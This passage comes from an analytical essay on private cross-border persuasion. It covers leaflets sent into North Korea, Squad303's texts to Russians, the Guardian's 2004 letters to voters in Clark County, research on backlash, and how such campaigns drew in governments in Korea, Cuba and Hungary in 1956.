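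People who risk their lives to leave a country are also a poor sample of those who live there. Researchers at Seoul National University, who question more than 100 new defectors each year, warn against generalizing from the answers because the group is so small, according to Fox News' *New North Korean defectors report solid support for Kim Jong Un*. A larger group would still exclude the people who stayed. Even if every defector had read a leaflet, researchers would need to know how many people read one and did not leave.

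Defectors disagree about the leaflets' effect. Kim's *North Korea Educates Residents That Touching Leaflets Causes 'Hand Rot'* reports a 2020 interview with a former army company commander from Hwanghae, the region just across the western part of the border. Leaflets were common there, and residents had to report them to security officers. The authorities taught people that chemicals on the paper would make their hands rot off after three years, and that anyone caught holding a leaflet would become a political prisoner, but people could still pick one up when nobody was looking.

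The commander denied that the leaflets had any propaganda effect, and asked whether even one reader in ten would decide to defect. But defecting is so dangerous that a leaflet would be remarkably effective if it persuaded one reader in a thousand to try, and the commander would probably never have noticed an effect that small.

Bae tells the opposite story, about a man from the same region who escaped by sea with his family in 2023. The man and his wife had been finding plastic bottles of rice from the South since childhood. They took the bottles as a sign that the outside world had not forgotten them, and said this was one of their reasons for leaving. Bae sends such bottles himself and was asking American politicians for support, so he had good reason to choose this family as his example. A hungry person can also use the rice without believing the message that comes with it.

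Twenty million leaflets over 13 years is less than one for each of North Korea's roughly 26 million people. In Project Revere's American towns, one leaflet per person, dropped all at once, got the message to 18% of residents. The commander said the balloons reach only the provinces along the border, so people there may have seen many leaflets while most of the country saw none. Bae reports that satellite trackers showed some of the balloons his campaign launched in January 2025 reaching the area around Kaesong, which is also near the border.

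The flash drives may have more effect than one would expect from their small number, because people can copy a file many times without changing it, whereas a rumour loses most of its content after a few retellings. Bae's campaign also sends devices for duplicating memory cards, presumably for this reason. It is not known how many people have copied the files.

### Texting random Russians

On 6 March 2022, ten days after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a group of Polish programmers called Squad303 opened a website that let anyone send messages to random Russians. Polskie Radio's *Polish programmers help break Putin’s censorship over Ukraine war* (2022) reports that the group had obtained about 20 million mobile phone numbers and 140 million email addresses of Russian people and companies. The site provided a ready-made message in Russian, so volunteers did not need to know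 the language.

This is the clearest case of private cross-border persuasion in this field. A representative of the group told The Record, in the interview *'We are unstoppable'*, that it had paid for the project itself and had no backing from any organisation. By the group's own count, volunteers had sent 30 million messages by mid-March, a figure that does not show how many were received or read.

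The Russian authorities quickly began filtering the texts. According to the representative, the group noticed in mid-March that phones in Russia showed only a hash sign instead of its ready-made texts. It rewrote every message and found that the filters took about six hours to block the new wording, so it planned to change the texts that often. A language model could word each message differently, which would get past a filter that looks for known sentences. The authorities could respond by blocking all texts from foreign numbers.

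The group also encouraged volunteers to email Russians an open letter against the war. The representative said that 7,000 scientists had signed it and that the authorities had removed it from the Russian internet. By forwarding a letter like this, a foreigner can show Russians that thousands of their compatriots oppose the war without inventing fake locals to make that point.

Nobody measured whether the messages changed opinions. The available evidence of how Russians responded is two volunteers' accounts, which Polskie Radio took from the *Wall Street Journal*. Titan Crawford, from Portland in the United States, texted 2,000 numbers. Most people never answered, some swore at him, and 15 had a conversation with him. Dey Correa, from Panama, sent 100 emails and got 20 replies. One person threatened America with a nuclear bomb, and the owner of a beauty salon wrote that she was Russian but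 did not support Putin.

Correa's reply rate was 20%, and Crawford's conversation rate was 0.75%. The rates differ partly because Correa's 20 replies include hostile ones and Crawford's 15 conversations do not. The email list also included companies, which are used to answering strangers.

### From a million messages to a few hundred people

Crawford's count allows a rough estimate of what a large texting campaign might achieve. If the woman in Lisbon sends a million texts and 0.75% lead to conversations, as in his count, she will have 7,500 conversations. If each one has a 4-point effect, she will change about 300 people's minds.

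The 4 is a guess, and the chatbot experiments provide a better figure. Chen and colleagues found that a conversation about tuition fees raised support by about 13 points immediately, of which about 5 points remained five weeks later. The 5-point figure is better for a campaign about a war that may last for years, and it raises the estimate to 375 people. The 9.4 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in Britain can't be used here because they are an average movement along a scale.

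The table starts with the original guess and then varies the assumptions. Every row after the first three uses the 5-point effect.

| Assumption | Conversations | People changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75% conversation rate, 4-point effect | 7,500 | 300 |
| 13-point effect, straight after the conversation | 7,500 | 975 |
| 5-point effect, five weeks later | 7,500 | 375 |
| Conversation rate of 0.4% | 4,000 | 200 |
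| Conversation rate of 1.2% | 12,000 | 600 |
| Conversation rate of 20%, if all of Correa's replies count | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| Only 14% of the effect survives outside an experiment | 7,500 | about 50 |
| 80% of the people who reply already agree | 7,500 | 150 |

With 15 conversations from 2,000 texts, chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.2%. The uncertainty is much larger than that, because Crawford is one volunteer and newspapers are more likely to interview people who got replies than people who heard nothing back. He also sent his texts before the group noticed the Russian filters. But his rate is close to what Chen and colleagues got when they offered Americans a dollar to chat with an AI. A little under 1% of those who saw the advertisement took part.

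The 14% is the median expert guess that Chen and colleagues collected for video advertisements, and it may not apply to conversations. The last row assumes that the 5-point effect came from a group in which half the people already agreed, which means one in ten of the others changed their minds. If 80% of the Russians who reply already oppose the war, 1,500 are left to persuade, and one in ten of them is 150 people.

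AI might not change any of these rates, but it would make the conversations possible. An AI could hold all 7,500 in a day. At nine minutes each, the average in the British experiments, they would take the woman in Lisbon 1,125 hours, or about 28 weeks of full-time work, in a language she can't read.

Even so, if all of Squad303's claimed 30 million messages had led to AI conversations at these rates, with the 5-point effect, only about 11,000 people would have changed their minds in a country of more than 140 million. Word of mouth would add few more: if it worked as it did in the eight American towns, about one extra person would hear the message secondhand for every eight who received it.

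The calculation leaves out people who read the text but don't reply, and they could matter more than those who do. If 100,000 people read it without replying and one in 200 changed their mind, that would be 500 people, more than the conversations persuaded. No study has measured how a single text from a foreigner affects someone who reads it but doesn't reply.

It could also make some recipients more supportive of the war. If one in 2,000 reacted that way, that would be 500 people, more than the 375 from the conversations, and Crawford's count of 15 conversations would not have shown it. He did get abuse from some of the people he texted, as did the Britons who wrote to voters in Ohio in 2004.

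## When foreign persuasion backfires

In 2004, Britons wrote to people in Clark County, Ohio, in response to an appeal from the *Guardian*, a left-leaning British newspaper that wanted John Kerry to defeat President George W. Bush. The county had narrowly voted Democratic in 2000 but narrowly voted for Bush that November, and the campaign became a standard example of foreign persuasion that backfires. The vote is much weaker evidence of this than it looks, partly because "backlash" can mean several different things.

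### Four meanings of backlash

| What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Reversal: readers move away from the position the foreigner argued for | Researchers choose at random who gets the message, and those who get it end up agreeing less than those who don't |
| Discounting: readers give an argument less weight because of who sent it | The same argument persuades fewer people under a foreign name than under a local one |
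| Counter-mobilisation: people who already disagreed vote, donate or organise more | Turnout or donations rise among known opponents who heard about the campaign, even if nobody's opinion changes |
| Discrediting: a government or party uses the campaign to make local critics look like foreign agents | Officials start linking the critics to the campaign, and people who hear this trust the critics less |

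Only reversal is backlash in the strict sense. Discounting can leave a message with a small positive effect or none. Vote counts alone can't separate reversal from counter-mobilisation. When Serbian radio raised the nationalist vote in Croatian villages, for example, some of the extra votes may have come from nationalists who would otherwise have stayed at home.

The harm also falls on different people. If Russians discount a letter from the woman in Lisbon, she has wasted a few cents. If officials quote it as evidence that Russian opponents of the war work for foreigners, it hurts those opponents, who never asked for her help.

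### Operation Clark County

Ian Katz, a features editor at the *Guardian*, came up with the campaign during an ideas session in a London pub. Griffith Review's *Bush vs Guardian* quotes him as reasoning that White House policy might now influence British political life as much as British voters did. The paper paid the county $25 for a list of voters who had registered without a party, according to AlterNet. Anyone who entered an email address on its website received one voter's name and address, and the site never gave out the same name twice. The *Guardian* told readers that charm would work better than hectoring, and offered the writers of the four best letters a trip to the county.

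Readers took about 14,000 names. Nobody knows how many letters they sent, because some American opponents of the campaign requested names only to keep them from genuine letter-writers. Many of the voters had also already made up their minds. The Independent's *Lady Antonia of Clark County* reports that some had skipped the party primaries but knew whom they wanted.

The model letters the *Guardian* published were not very tactful. The film director Ken Loach told Americans that the world saw their country as "the greatest bully on earth", and the author Antonia Fraser condemned its "savage, militaristic foreign policy". A reader in Germany who followed the paper's lead began by apologising in case the letter gave offence.

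AlterNet interviewed a few people in the county. Terry Brown, whose son got a letter, said the insult would probably have made him vote for Bush if he had been undecided. That would have been reversal, but he had already made up his mind. Beverly Coale, whose mother got one, said people there would not listen to anyone who sent them a letter, which is discounting. Dawn Brink, who got the letter from Germany, was undecided. She found it interesting but said it would not settle her vote.

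Before the letters arrived, local Republicans predicted that they would mobilise Republican voters. Dan Harkins, the party's county chairman, called the campaign a gift that had firmed up his base. Afterwards a spokesman for the Ohio party said that it had "fired up our side" across the state, according to Blyth in the trade paper *Press Gazette*. Both men had reason to exaggerate. Sharon Manitta of Democrats Abroad had the opposite interest, but she also expected the letters to win votes for Bush. Nobody measured whether they did.

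The *Guardian* ended the campaign early. Americans had sent abusive emails to 53 of its journalists, some of whom received more than 700, and a hacker had brought down the website. The paper also cancelled the winners' trip to Clark County.

### What the votes show

In 2000 Al Gore beat Bush in Clark County by 324 votes, 27,984 to 27,660, according to Polidata's *Election Yearbook for Ohio*. In 2004 Bush beat Kerry there by 1,406 votes, 34,941 to 33,535, according to Polidata's *Election History for Ohio*. Clark was the only one of Ohio's 88 counties to switch from Gore to Bush. In The Vindicator's *The big highlights from Nov. 2*, a columnist offered the switch as proof that the campaign had backfired.

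The claim is true but proves little. Of the 16 counties Gore won, Clark had the smallest margin, so it needed the smallest shift to flip. Belmont County moved twice as far towards Bush, but Gore had won it by 11 points, so Kerry still carried it.

The table gives each winner's lead as a percentage of all votes, and how much that lead shifted between the two elections. The shifts come from unrounded figures, so some differ by a tenth of a point from what the rounded leads would give.

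| Place | Lead in 2000 | Lead in 2004 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | Gore 0.6 | Bush 2.0 | 2.6 to Bush |
| Champaign (neighbour) | Bush 20.8 | Bush 25.3 | 4.5 to Bush |
| Greene (neighbour) | Bush 19.8 | Bush 22.5 | 2.8 to Bush |
| Madison (neighbour) | Bush 24.6 | Bush 28.2 | 3.7 to Bush |
| Miami (neighbour) | Bush 24.4 | Bush 31.7 | 7.3 to Bush |
| Montgomery (neighbour) | Gore 2.1 | Kerry 1.6 | 0.4 to Bush |
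| Belmont | Gore 11.1 | Kerry 6.0 | 5.2 to Bush |
| Stark | Bush 1.8 | Kerry 1.7 | 3.4 to Kerry |
| All of Ohio | Bush 3.5 | Bush 2.1 | 1.4 to Kerry |

The best argument for a backlash is that Clark County moved 2.6 points towards Bush while Ohio moved 1.4 points towards Kerry, so a statewide swing can't explain the result. Two days after the election, Daniel (2004) dismissed the backlash story in *What happened in Clark County?* because the county had voted almost exactly as the state did. That was true in 2004, but in 2000 the county had been about 4 points more Democratic than the state.

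The state is a poor comparison, though, because much of its movement towards Kerry came from big cities. Franklin County, which contains Columbus, moved 8.2 points towards Kerry. Four of Clark's five neighbours moved further towards Bush than Clark did, and nobody in Britain was writing to their voters. Together, the five neighbours moved only 1.9 points towards Bush, because Montgomery, which contains Dayton, has most of the voters and moved less towards Bush. Clark moved about 0.75 points further than the five combined, a difference that about 260 people switching from Kerry to Bush would produce.

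Clark's shift towards Bush looks more unusual beside those of counties that were as evenly divided. In 2000 the margin was less than 5 points in 12 Ohio counties, including Clark. Of the other 11, only Harrison moved further towards Bush, and five moved towards Kerry. Across the state, though, 27 counties moved further towards Bush than Clark did. If the letters had no effect and Clark were picked at random, the chance of a shift at least as large would be 28 in 88, or about 32%. The *Guardian* didn't pick it at random, so this is only a rough guide to how ordinary the shift was.

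The other explanations that people gave in 2004 vary in quality:

- **Turnout.** UPI reported that turnout in the county had almost doubled. The agency gave 35,644 votes for 2000, when Bush and Gore had actually received 55,644 between them. Votes cast rose by 19.5% in Clark and 19.7% in Ohio, so the letters did not bring out an unusual crowd. Republicans could still have turned out more than other voters did.
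- **The marriage referendum.** On the same day Ohioans approved a constitutional amendment against same-sex marriage, with 61.7% in favour according to The Free Press, an Ohio news site. The Los Angeles Times' *Republicans Beat Democrats in Ohio Ground Game* partly credits the amendment for the Republican turnout. The *Guardian* highlighted a suggestion that it had brought out an extra 5,000 conservatives. That seems high if it refers to Clark, where only 11,248 more people voted than in 2000. The amendment was also on the ballot in every county, so it explains Clark's result only if people there cared more about it than other Ohioans did.
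- **Minor candidates.** Candidates other than Bush and Gore took 3.3% of Clark's vote in 2000 and only 0.5% in 2004. Kerry's share was 48.7%, slightly above Gore's 48.6%, while Bush's rose from 48.1% to 50.8%. In Ohio as a whole the Democratic share rose by 2.3 points. The puzzle is therefore why Kerry failed to gain in Clark, since his party's share did not fall there.

A longer-term shift towards the Republicans may explain some of this. Akashic, a website with county statistics, lists a Republican lead of 2.5 points in Clark in 2008, when Barack Obama won Ohio by about 4.6. The county had moved another 7 points towards the Republicans relative to the state, without any letters from Britain. The economy would have favoured the Democrats in 2004, because The Christian Science Monitor's *In Ohio, election battles have cooled, but peace is uneasy* reports that the county had lost more than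 11% of its jobs since 2000. It also calls the county culturally conservative and one of the places both campaigns targeted most heavily.

The letters probably didn't decide the county. To turn a Kerry win into a loss, they would have had to make about 700 people switch to Bush, or one recipient in 20 if all 14,000 letters arrived. They could have moved fewer voters to Bush, or produced a small gain for Kerry that other forces hid. The television coverage reached far more people than the letters, and comparing counties can't detect its effect because viewers all over Ohio saw it.

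If the *Guardian* had randomly held back half of the names, public voting records would have shown whether the letters made people more likely to vote, and a survey would have shown who they voted for.

### Endorsements and criticism from abroad

Experiments can isolate the effect of a foreign intervention in an election. For *Taking Sides in Other People's Elections* (2012), Daniel Corstange and Nikolay Marinov ran one in Lebanon after its 2009 parliamentary election, in which the United States favoured one coalition and Iran the other. They told some people that a foreign power had taken a side and others that it had supported the electoral process, then asked them what relations they wanted with that country.

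People became polarised when the foreign power took a side. Those who shared its preference became friendlier towards it, and those who didn't became more hostile. Support for the process did not divide people in this way. But the experiment measured people's views of the foreign power, so it doesn't show whether anybody would have voted differently.

Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks found a similar split in *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* (2020). They described to Americans elections in which a foreign country had endorsed a candidate, made threats, or run operations such as spreading false information. Even an endorsement, the mildest of these, divided people by party. They condemned the interference more when it helped the other party than when it helped their own.

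A foreign endorsement therefore seems to anger mostly people who already opposed the candidate. That could mobilise them against the candidate, as Ohio's Republicans said it did, without changing any undecided voter's mind. A private person's endorsement might anger people less than a government's, but Tomz and Weeks tested only endorsements by countries. In Clark County, private letters provoked a lot of anger.

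The best evidence that foreign criticism can discredit local campaigners comes from China. Its censors could hide foreign criticism of the country's human rights record, but state media often choose to report it. Jamie Gruffydd-Jones explains in *Citizens and Condemnation* (2019) and the book *Hostile Forces* (2022) that criticism from a rival, above all the United States, lets the Communist Party present a question of justice as a contest between nations. In his survey experiments, American criticism could make Chinese respondents more defensive about their country's record. Local campaigners for the same cause then appear to side with the rival.

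This matters to a private persuader because the government chooses which messages its public hears about. Officials in Moscow could ignore the woman in Lisbon or read her worst letter aloud on the evening news. AI makes it easier for them to find a damaging letter. If she sends 10,000 different letters in a language she can't read, at least one will probably contain a false claim or an insult that they can broadcast.

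### Corrections that don't backfire

Older research suggested that people hold their views more firmly even when someone only corrects their facts. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it had them. Many people concluded that arguing with committed partisans is useless or counterproductive.

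Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested for backfire much more widely in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019). In five experiments with more than 10,100 people, they corrected claims on 52 issues, choosing ones where partisans should have been most likely to resist. They found no correction that backfired. On the whole, people moved towards the facts, even when the facts were awkward for their own side.

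Later studies have mostly found the same. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock found no backlash in three large experiments, published in 2020, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. In 2021, Porter and Wood reported that fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain, and that most of these gains lasted more than two weeks.

These results are compatible with those from Lebanon and China, because Wood and Porter asked whether people believed a fact, while Corstange and Marinov asked how people felt about a foreigner who had taken a side. Someone can accept a fact and still resent the person who supplied it, or accept it and vote as before. Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood found the second pattern among Donald Trump's supporters, who accepted corrections of his claims without thinking less of him.

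The correction studies also took place in an easier setting than a private foreigner faces. The participants had agreed to take part, and the corrections did not come from a foreigner who wanted something from them. Still, the research suggests that when the woman in Lisbon's letter gives a checkable fact about Russian casualties, it is unlikely to make readers believe the opposite. Telling them what to think of their country is riskier, and much of what the *Guardian* printed did that.

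### How an average of zero can hide a split

Suppose 40% of a foreign public already agree with the speaker and 60% don't. A letter moves the first group 6 points towards the speaker's position on a 100-point scale, and the second group 4 points away from it. The average effect is:

p × a − (1 − p) × b = 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 4 = 0

Here p is the share who already agree, a is how far they move towards the speaker, and b is how far the others move away. The average shift is zero, but the two camps are 10 points further apart. Russian television had a similar effect in Ukraine, pushing both sides towards the extremes.

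To find such a split, researchers have to ask people's opinions before sending the message and then compare its effects on each group. They should choose the groups in advance, since dividing a sample in enough ways will eventually turn up a group that seems to have moved against the message. They can also check whether answers are more spread out among people who got the message, which is a warning sign even when the average hasn't changed.

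If a sample splits evenly into supporters and opponents, the difference between the effects on the two groups has twice the margin of error of the overall effect, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many people.

The woman in Lisbon might run a test in which 5,000 people get letters and 5,000 don't. Even if every letter arrives and everyone answers the survey, the margin of error is about 2 points for the overall effect and about 4 points for the difference between the two halves. Neither comparison is precise enough to detect a hostile reaction in one reader out of every 2,000.

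### Where backlash is most likely

No experiment has varied all the conditions that seem to provoke backlash, so their relative importance is a guess. The evidence of backlash is strongest for elections. People in Lebanon and the United States reacted to which side a foreigner took, and many Ohioans objected to foreigners saying anything about their vote. An election also gives angry people an immediate way to respond, and a party that wants them to.

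Rivalry between countries probably matters nearly as much. Gruffydd-Jones found that criticism from a rival was especially easy for China's government to use. The experiment that labelled a chatbot Chinese detected no loss of persuasiveness among Americans, but China had nothing to gain from that debate. A rival can also be an ally. Britain was America's closest ally in 2004, with troops fighting beside Americans in Iraq, but people who wrote to the *Guardian* brought up the Revolutionary War.

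National pride is easy to offend by accident. The letter-writers in Britain and Germany thought they were criticising a president, but some readers took the letters as an attack on America. Someone who can't read the language they are sending a message in is unlikely to notice such an insult in a draft. An AI might notice it, and asking one to flag lines that would insult a patriotic reader takes almost no effort, though nobody has tested whether this prevents backlash.

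Of the possible causes of backfire, unsolicited contact has the weakest direct evidence. Britons and Americans who imagined hearing from a campaign they opposed disliked it more when it tried to persuade them, but nobody has compared sending a foreign message to strangers with offering the same message to people who asked for it. Unsolicited messages could plausibly backfire more, since people can turn off a foreign radio station they dislike but can't choose whether to receive a letter.

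An unrequested letter to Russians about the war in Ukraine meets three of these conditions, and would meet the fourth if sent just before an election. The sender's best protection against backfire may be to send a few hundred letters first and have a Russian speaker read the angry replies.

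## How private campaigns draw in governments

Readers who resent a foreign message can ignore it or vote the other way. Their government can retaliate against the sender's country or punish the readers. Escalation between governments usually takes four steps, and somebody could stop it at each one.

| Step | What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A private person or group sends a message or an object across a border | The sender holds back, or the sender's government prevents the launch |
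| 2 | The target government treats this as an act of the sender's state | The sender's government disowns the act and shows who was responsible |
| 3 | The target government retaliates | It ignores the message, blocks it or only protests |
| 4 | The sender's government hits back | It puts up with the retaliation or only protests |

A government that blames the sender's state in step 2 may be mistaken, or it may know the accusation is false but find it useful. The accusation may also be true. Radio Free Europe, for example, called itself private for about twenty years while the CIA provided most of its funding.

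### Balloons across the Korean border

North Korea holds the South Korean government responsible for the leaflets that activists send north by balloon. Vu, a political scientist at Boston College, described the long dispute over the leaflets in a 2024 piece for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. In 2012 the North threatened to open fire if the South did not block a launch. The South took the threat seriously and sealed off the launch site, and the confrontation went no further.

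In October 2014, South Korean activists launched balloons carrying leaflets near the border with North Korea on the anniversary of its ruling party. North Korean soldiers shot at the balloons with anti-aircraft machine guns and also fired at South Korean positions, and South Korean troops fired back. Nobody was hurt. North Korea chose to shoot, but a few private citizens had prompted it. Less than a week earlier, senior North Korean officials had made a surprise visit to the South and agreed to resume high-level talks, which the South Korean government wanted. After the shooting, North Korea demanded an end to the leaflets, and the talks never took place.

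In April 2018, the leaders of the two Koreas promised in the Panmunjom Declaration to stop leaflets and loudspeaker broadcasts along the border. After that, any activist who sent leaflets north by balloon could make it look as if the South Korean president had broken that promise.

On 4 June 2020, a few days after activists in South Korea launched leaflet balloons across the border, Kim Yo-jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, threatened to close the liaison office in Kaesong, where officials from the two countries had worked side by side. Seoul said within hours that it would prepare a law against the launches. On 16 June the North blew up the building anyway. Seoul protested but did not retaliate, and the escalation stopped a week later when Kim Jong-un suspended his army's plans for further action.

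In 2024 it did not stop there. South Korea's Constitutional Court had struck down the leaflet ban the year before, and in late May the North sent more than 260 balloons carrying rubbish and excrement. The next two weeks went as follows:

- **2 June.** The North said it would stop, but would start again if more leaflets came.
- **4 June.** South Korea suspended what was left of a 2018 agreement meant to prevent clashes along the border.
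- **6 June.** An activist group launched 200,000 more leaflets.
- **8 June.** The North sent more rubbish.
- **9 June.** South Korea switched on its propaganda loudspeakers for the first time in six years.

One private group restarted the exchange four days after North Korea offered to pause it. The South Korean government could have asked the group to wait, but declined to, citing the court's ruling on free expression. It could also have left the loudspeakers off, as Vu in effect advised when he urged Seoul not to escalate.

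The leaflets were not to blame for the end of the military agreement. Most of it had collapsed in November 2023, when the North launched a spy satellite and the South suspended part of the agreement in response. The North then renounced all of it, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. The rubbish balloons gave the South a reason to take the last formal step in ending it.

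The balloon exchange then became useful to South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol. In October 2024 North Korea accused the South of flying drones over Pyongyang three times to drop leaflets. Tension rose sharply but no clash followed, according to Michigan Public's *Ousted South Korean President Yoon given prison term for drone flights* (2026). In June 2026 a Seoul court found that Yoon had ordered the military drone flights to provoke the North and create a pretext for declaring martial law in December 2024. It sentenced him to 30 years in prison, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon sentenced to 30 years in prison in drone infiltration case* (2026). His lawyers argued that the flights were a legitimate response to the North's rubbish balloons.

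On 4 December 2026 an appeals court cut former President Yoon's sentence on charges over the North Korea drone incursion to 23 years. It held that the crime of "benefiting the enemy" requires actual damage to the country's military interests, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). But it agreed that he had approved the operation to create conditions for martial law, and called the attempt to trigger a provocation "highly reprehensible".

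The activists had no part in Yoon's plan, but their leaflets helped start the exchange that his lawyers later cited as his excuse. A government that wants a crisis can find one more easily when private citizens keep a dispute going.

### Who flew the drones in 2025 and 2026

On 10 January 2026 North Korea published photographs of a crashed drone and accused the South of violating its airspace again. Seoul denied that its military was involved. Lee Jae-myung, Yoon's successor as president, said that a government flight would be like "firing a shot into the North", according to The Star's *Govt spy agency raided over drone flights into North* (2026).

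Three civilians from a small drone manufacturer had flown the drones. They were its chief executive, its director for North Korean affairs, and another director, a graduate student in his thirties surnamed Oh. The Asia Business Daily's *Prosecution Indicts Drone Company Officials for Four Unauthorized North Korea Flights* reports that, according to prosecutors, the men sent drones from Ganghwa Island over Kaesong and Pyongsan County between September 2025 and January 2026 to test them for their business. The drones were meant to film on the way and land back in the South, but two of the four flights crashed in the North. One of the men gave a different motive, saying he was measuring radiation from a uranium plant at Pyongsan.

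The drone flights into North Korea are the best-documented recent case of a government having to answer for private people, although they were not persuasion, since the drones filmed and nobody has accused the men of dropping leaflets. The flights were also not entirely private. President Lee said investigators had found that an employee of the National Intelligence Service and a serving military official were involved (Shim 2026, *South Korea's Lee expresses regret to North Korea over drone incursion*). In February investigators had been looking at three soldiers and one intelligence employee, and in April the Institute for the Study of War counted two officers and one employee.

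According to Lee Dae-hee's 2026 report for the Korean news site Pressian, Oh had worked on contract in Yoon's presidential office and had received money from military intelligence as a collaborator in its operations against North Korea. He also ran two small news websites. An intelligence officer allegedly used them as fronts and paid about 10 million won (less than $8,000) towards their expenses.

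The inquiry concluded that these people had acted without the government's authorisation, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Pyongyang's Mixed Messages to Lee*. That is probably the best available answer, since civilians flew the drones and, although a few officials were involved, no evidence has emerged that Lee's government ordered the flights. But North Korea had good reason to doubt the first denial, because in 2024 President Yoon's defence ministry had said it could neither confirm nor deny flights that a court later found he had ordered.

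On 6 April 2026 Lee expressed regret for the "unnecessary military tensions" that reckless individuals had caused. North Korea's Kim Yo-jong replied the same day. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea shows rare civility toward South*, she called Lee's statement wise and passed on her brother's praise for a "frank and broad-minded man's attitude". She also warned that the South would face severe consequences if such acts happened again, and told Seoul to give up trying to make contact.

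Lee's statement seems to have kept the second step from leading to the third. He could offer more than a denial because police and military investigators had already raided 18 places, including two intelligence agencies, and prosecutors had charged the flyers.

In September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Oh to eight months in prison and the other two men to six months, all suspended for two years, according to The Korea Times' *3 civilians get suspended prison terms for flying drones into N. Korea* (2026). Prosecutors had asked for five years for Oh. The court convicted the men of flying drones heavier than 2 kilograms without telling the land ministry first. It acquitted them of benefiting the enemy because prosecutors had not proved that the drones carried memory cards or gave away any meaningful military information.

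### Did Pyongyang want a pretext?

Some observers think North Korea uses leaflets as an excuse for things it wants to do anyway. The events of 2020 fit this view best. The North destroyed the liaison office after Seoul had promised the law it was demanding. Its nuclear talks with the United States had failed the year before, and sanctions were still in place. The office had stood empty since January because of the pandemic, so the North lost little by blowing it up. In 2022 the North blamed its coronavirus outbreak on leaflets from the South. The claim was almost certainly false and would have been convenient at home.

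Vu disagrees and warns against dismissing the threats as empty. North Korea has made the same complaint under liberal and conservative presidents in the South. In 2018, when relations were unusually good, it had a ban on leaflets written into the Panmunjom Declaration. If it had valued the leaflets only as an excuse, it would have had no reason to bargain them away. In 2024 it responded with rubbish, although it could have used guns as it did in 2014, and Vu concludes that it wanted to stop the leaflets without a fight.

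Both views can be partly right. North Korea probably wants the leaflets to stop, and how harshly it responds depends on what else it is angry about. If so, stopping the launches would prevent some incidents without improving relations much.

The latest crisis had a different cause. In September 2026, land mine explosions in the border zone injured three South Korean soldiers. Seoul concluded that the mines were North Korean, which the North denied. On 19 October, Kim Yo-jong complained that the South had made 2,870 loudspeaker broadcasts and fired 201 warning shots since the start of August, according to The Korea Times' *NK leader's sister calls situation at southern border 'very unstable'* (2026). The South's military was using both to turn back Northern soldiers who crossed the border line. Two days later, she announced that the North would be running its own propaganda loudspeakers along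 the whole border by the end of the month. As of 1 November, the South's military had not confirmed any Northern broadcasts, according to *Kim Yo-jong Warned of Resuming Loudspeakers in October* (Kim, 2026).

### Leaflets over Havana and the planes Cuba shot down

Brothers to the Rescue was a group of Cuban exiles in Miami who flew small planes over the Florida Straits to look for people fleeing Cuba on rafts. In July 1995 its founder, José Basulto, flew low over Havana and dropped religious medals and bumper stickers. On 9 and 13 January 1996 the group dropped leaflets that reached the city, about half a million by its own count. The leaflets carried articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and encouraged Cubans to work for change. Basulto said his pilots had released them outside Cuban airspace and the wind had carried them in. Cuba said the planes had entered its airspace.

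Six weeks later, on 24 February, three of the group's planes left Florida, this time not to drop leaflets but on what the group described as a search for rafters. A Cuban fighter shot down two of them, killing all four men on board: Carlos Costa, Armando Alejandre, Mario de la Peña and Pablo Morales. Basulto escaped in the third plane. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, later found that Basulto's plane had briefly entered Cuban airspace but that Cuba had destroyed the other two outside it.

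The leaflets still contributed to what happened. Fidel Castro told American interviewers that after the January drops he had ordered the air force to prevent further flights of that kind. Cuba had also protested to Washington about the group many times.

The US government could have broken the chain at the first step by grounding Basulto. Its aviation regulator had begun proceedings against him after the 1995 flight, but he still had his pilot's licence. Richard Nuccio, President Clinton's adviser on Cuba, warned the White House the night before the attack that Cuba might act. At the third step, Cuba's pilots could have tried to warn off the two planes or escort them away, since the planes were unarmed, propeller-driven and no danger to Havana.

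Clinton had been resisting the Helms-Burton bill, which tightened the American embargo on Cuba, but he signed it on 12 March. A few pilots had helped bring this about by provoking an attack on themselves. The act, which is still in force, wrote the embargo into law, so a president can no longer lift it without Congress.

The case has continued since Fidel Castro's death. In May 2026 the US government announced an indictment of his brother Raúl, who was Cuba's defence minister in 1996, on charges that included murder and destruction of an airplane. On 19 October, Florida added a charge of conspiracy to commit first-degree murder (Fischer, 2026, *Florida brings more charges against former Cuba president Raul Castro*). The state's attorney general accuses him of sending spies to infiltrate the group and ordering the attack. Castro is 95 and may never appear in a US court, but the attorney general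 expects the arrest warrant to keep him out of any country that extradites to the United States.

### What happens to the audience

In Korea and Cuba, the retaliation was against the senders' side. More often it is against the audience, because their own government can easily punish them. The Hungarian uprising of 1956 is the standard example of listeners who may have suffered because of what foreign broadcasts told them.

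The uprising grew out of a student demonstration in Budapest on 23 October, and Radio Free Europe did not start it. But once the fighting began, some programmes in its Hungarian service, written by exiles in Munich, broke the station's rules. A presenter who used the name "Colonel Bell" told listeners that continued fighting would help their case at the United Nations, and implied that foreign help might follow if they set up a central military command. Another programme explained how to fight tanks. On 4 November, as Soviet troops attacked Budapest, the station's press review quoted a British newspaper's prediction that if the Hungarians held out for three or four days, pressure on the United States to send military help would become "irresistible".

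No help was on its way. About 2,500 Hungarians died and some 200,000 fled the country.

William Griffith, the station's American political adviser, reviewed 308 of the Hungarian scripts that December. He found that 16 of them distorted the station's policy or applied it badly, and he considered the programmes above the worst. The government of West Germany, where the station was based, also investigated. It found no promise of armed help but said that some remarks could have caused misunderstandings. A UN committee reported in 1957 that the broadcasts had helped create an impression that support might come. Charles Gati, a young reporter in Budapest at the time, is harsher in *Failed Illusions* (2006). He blames the station for attacking Imre Nagy, the reforming communist prime minister, when Nagy needed support.

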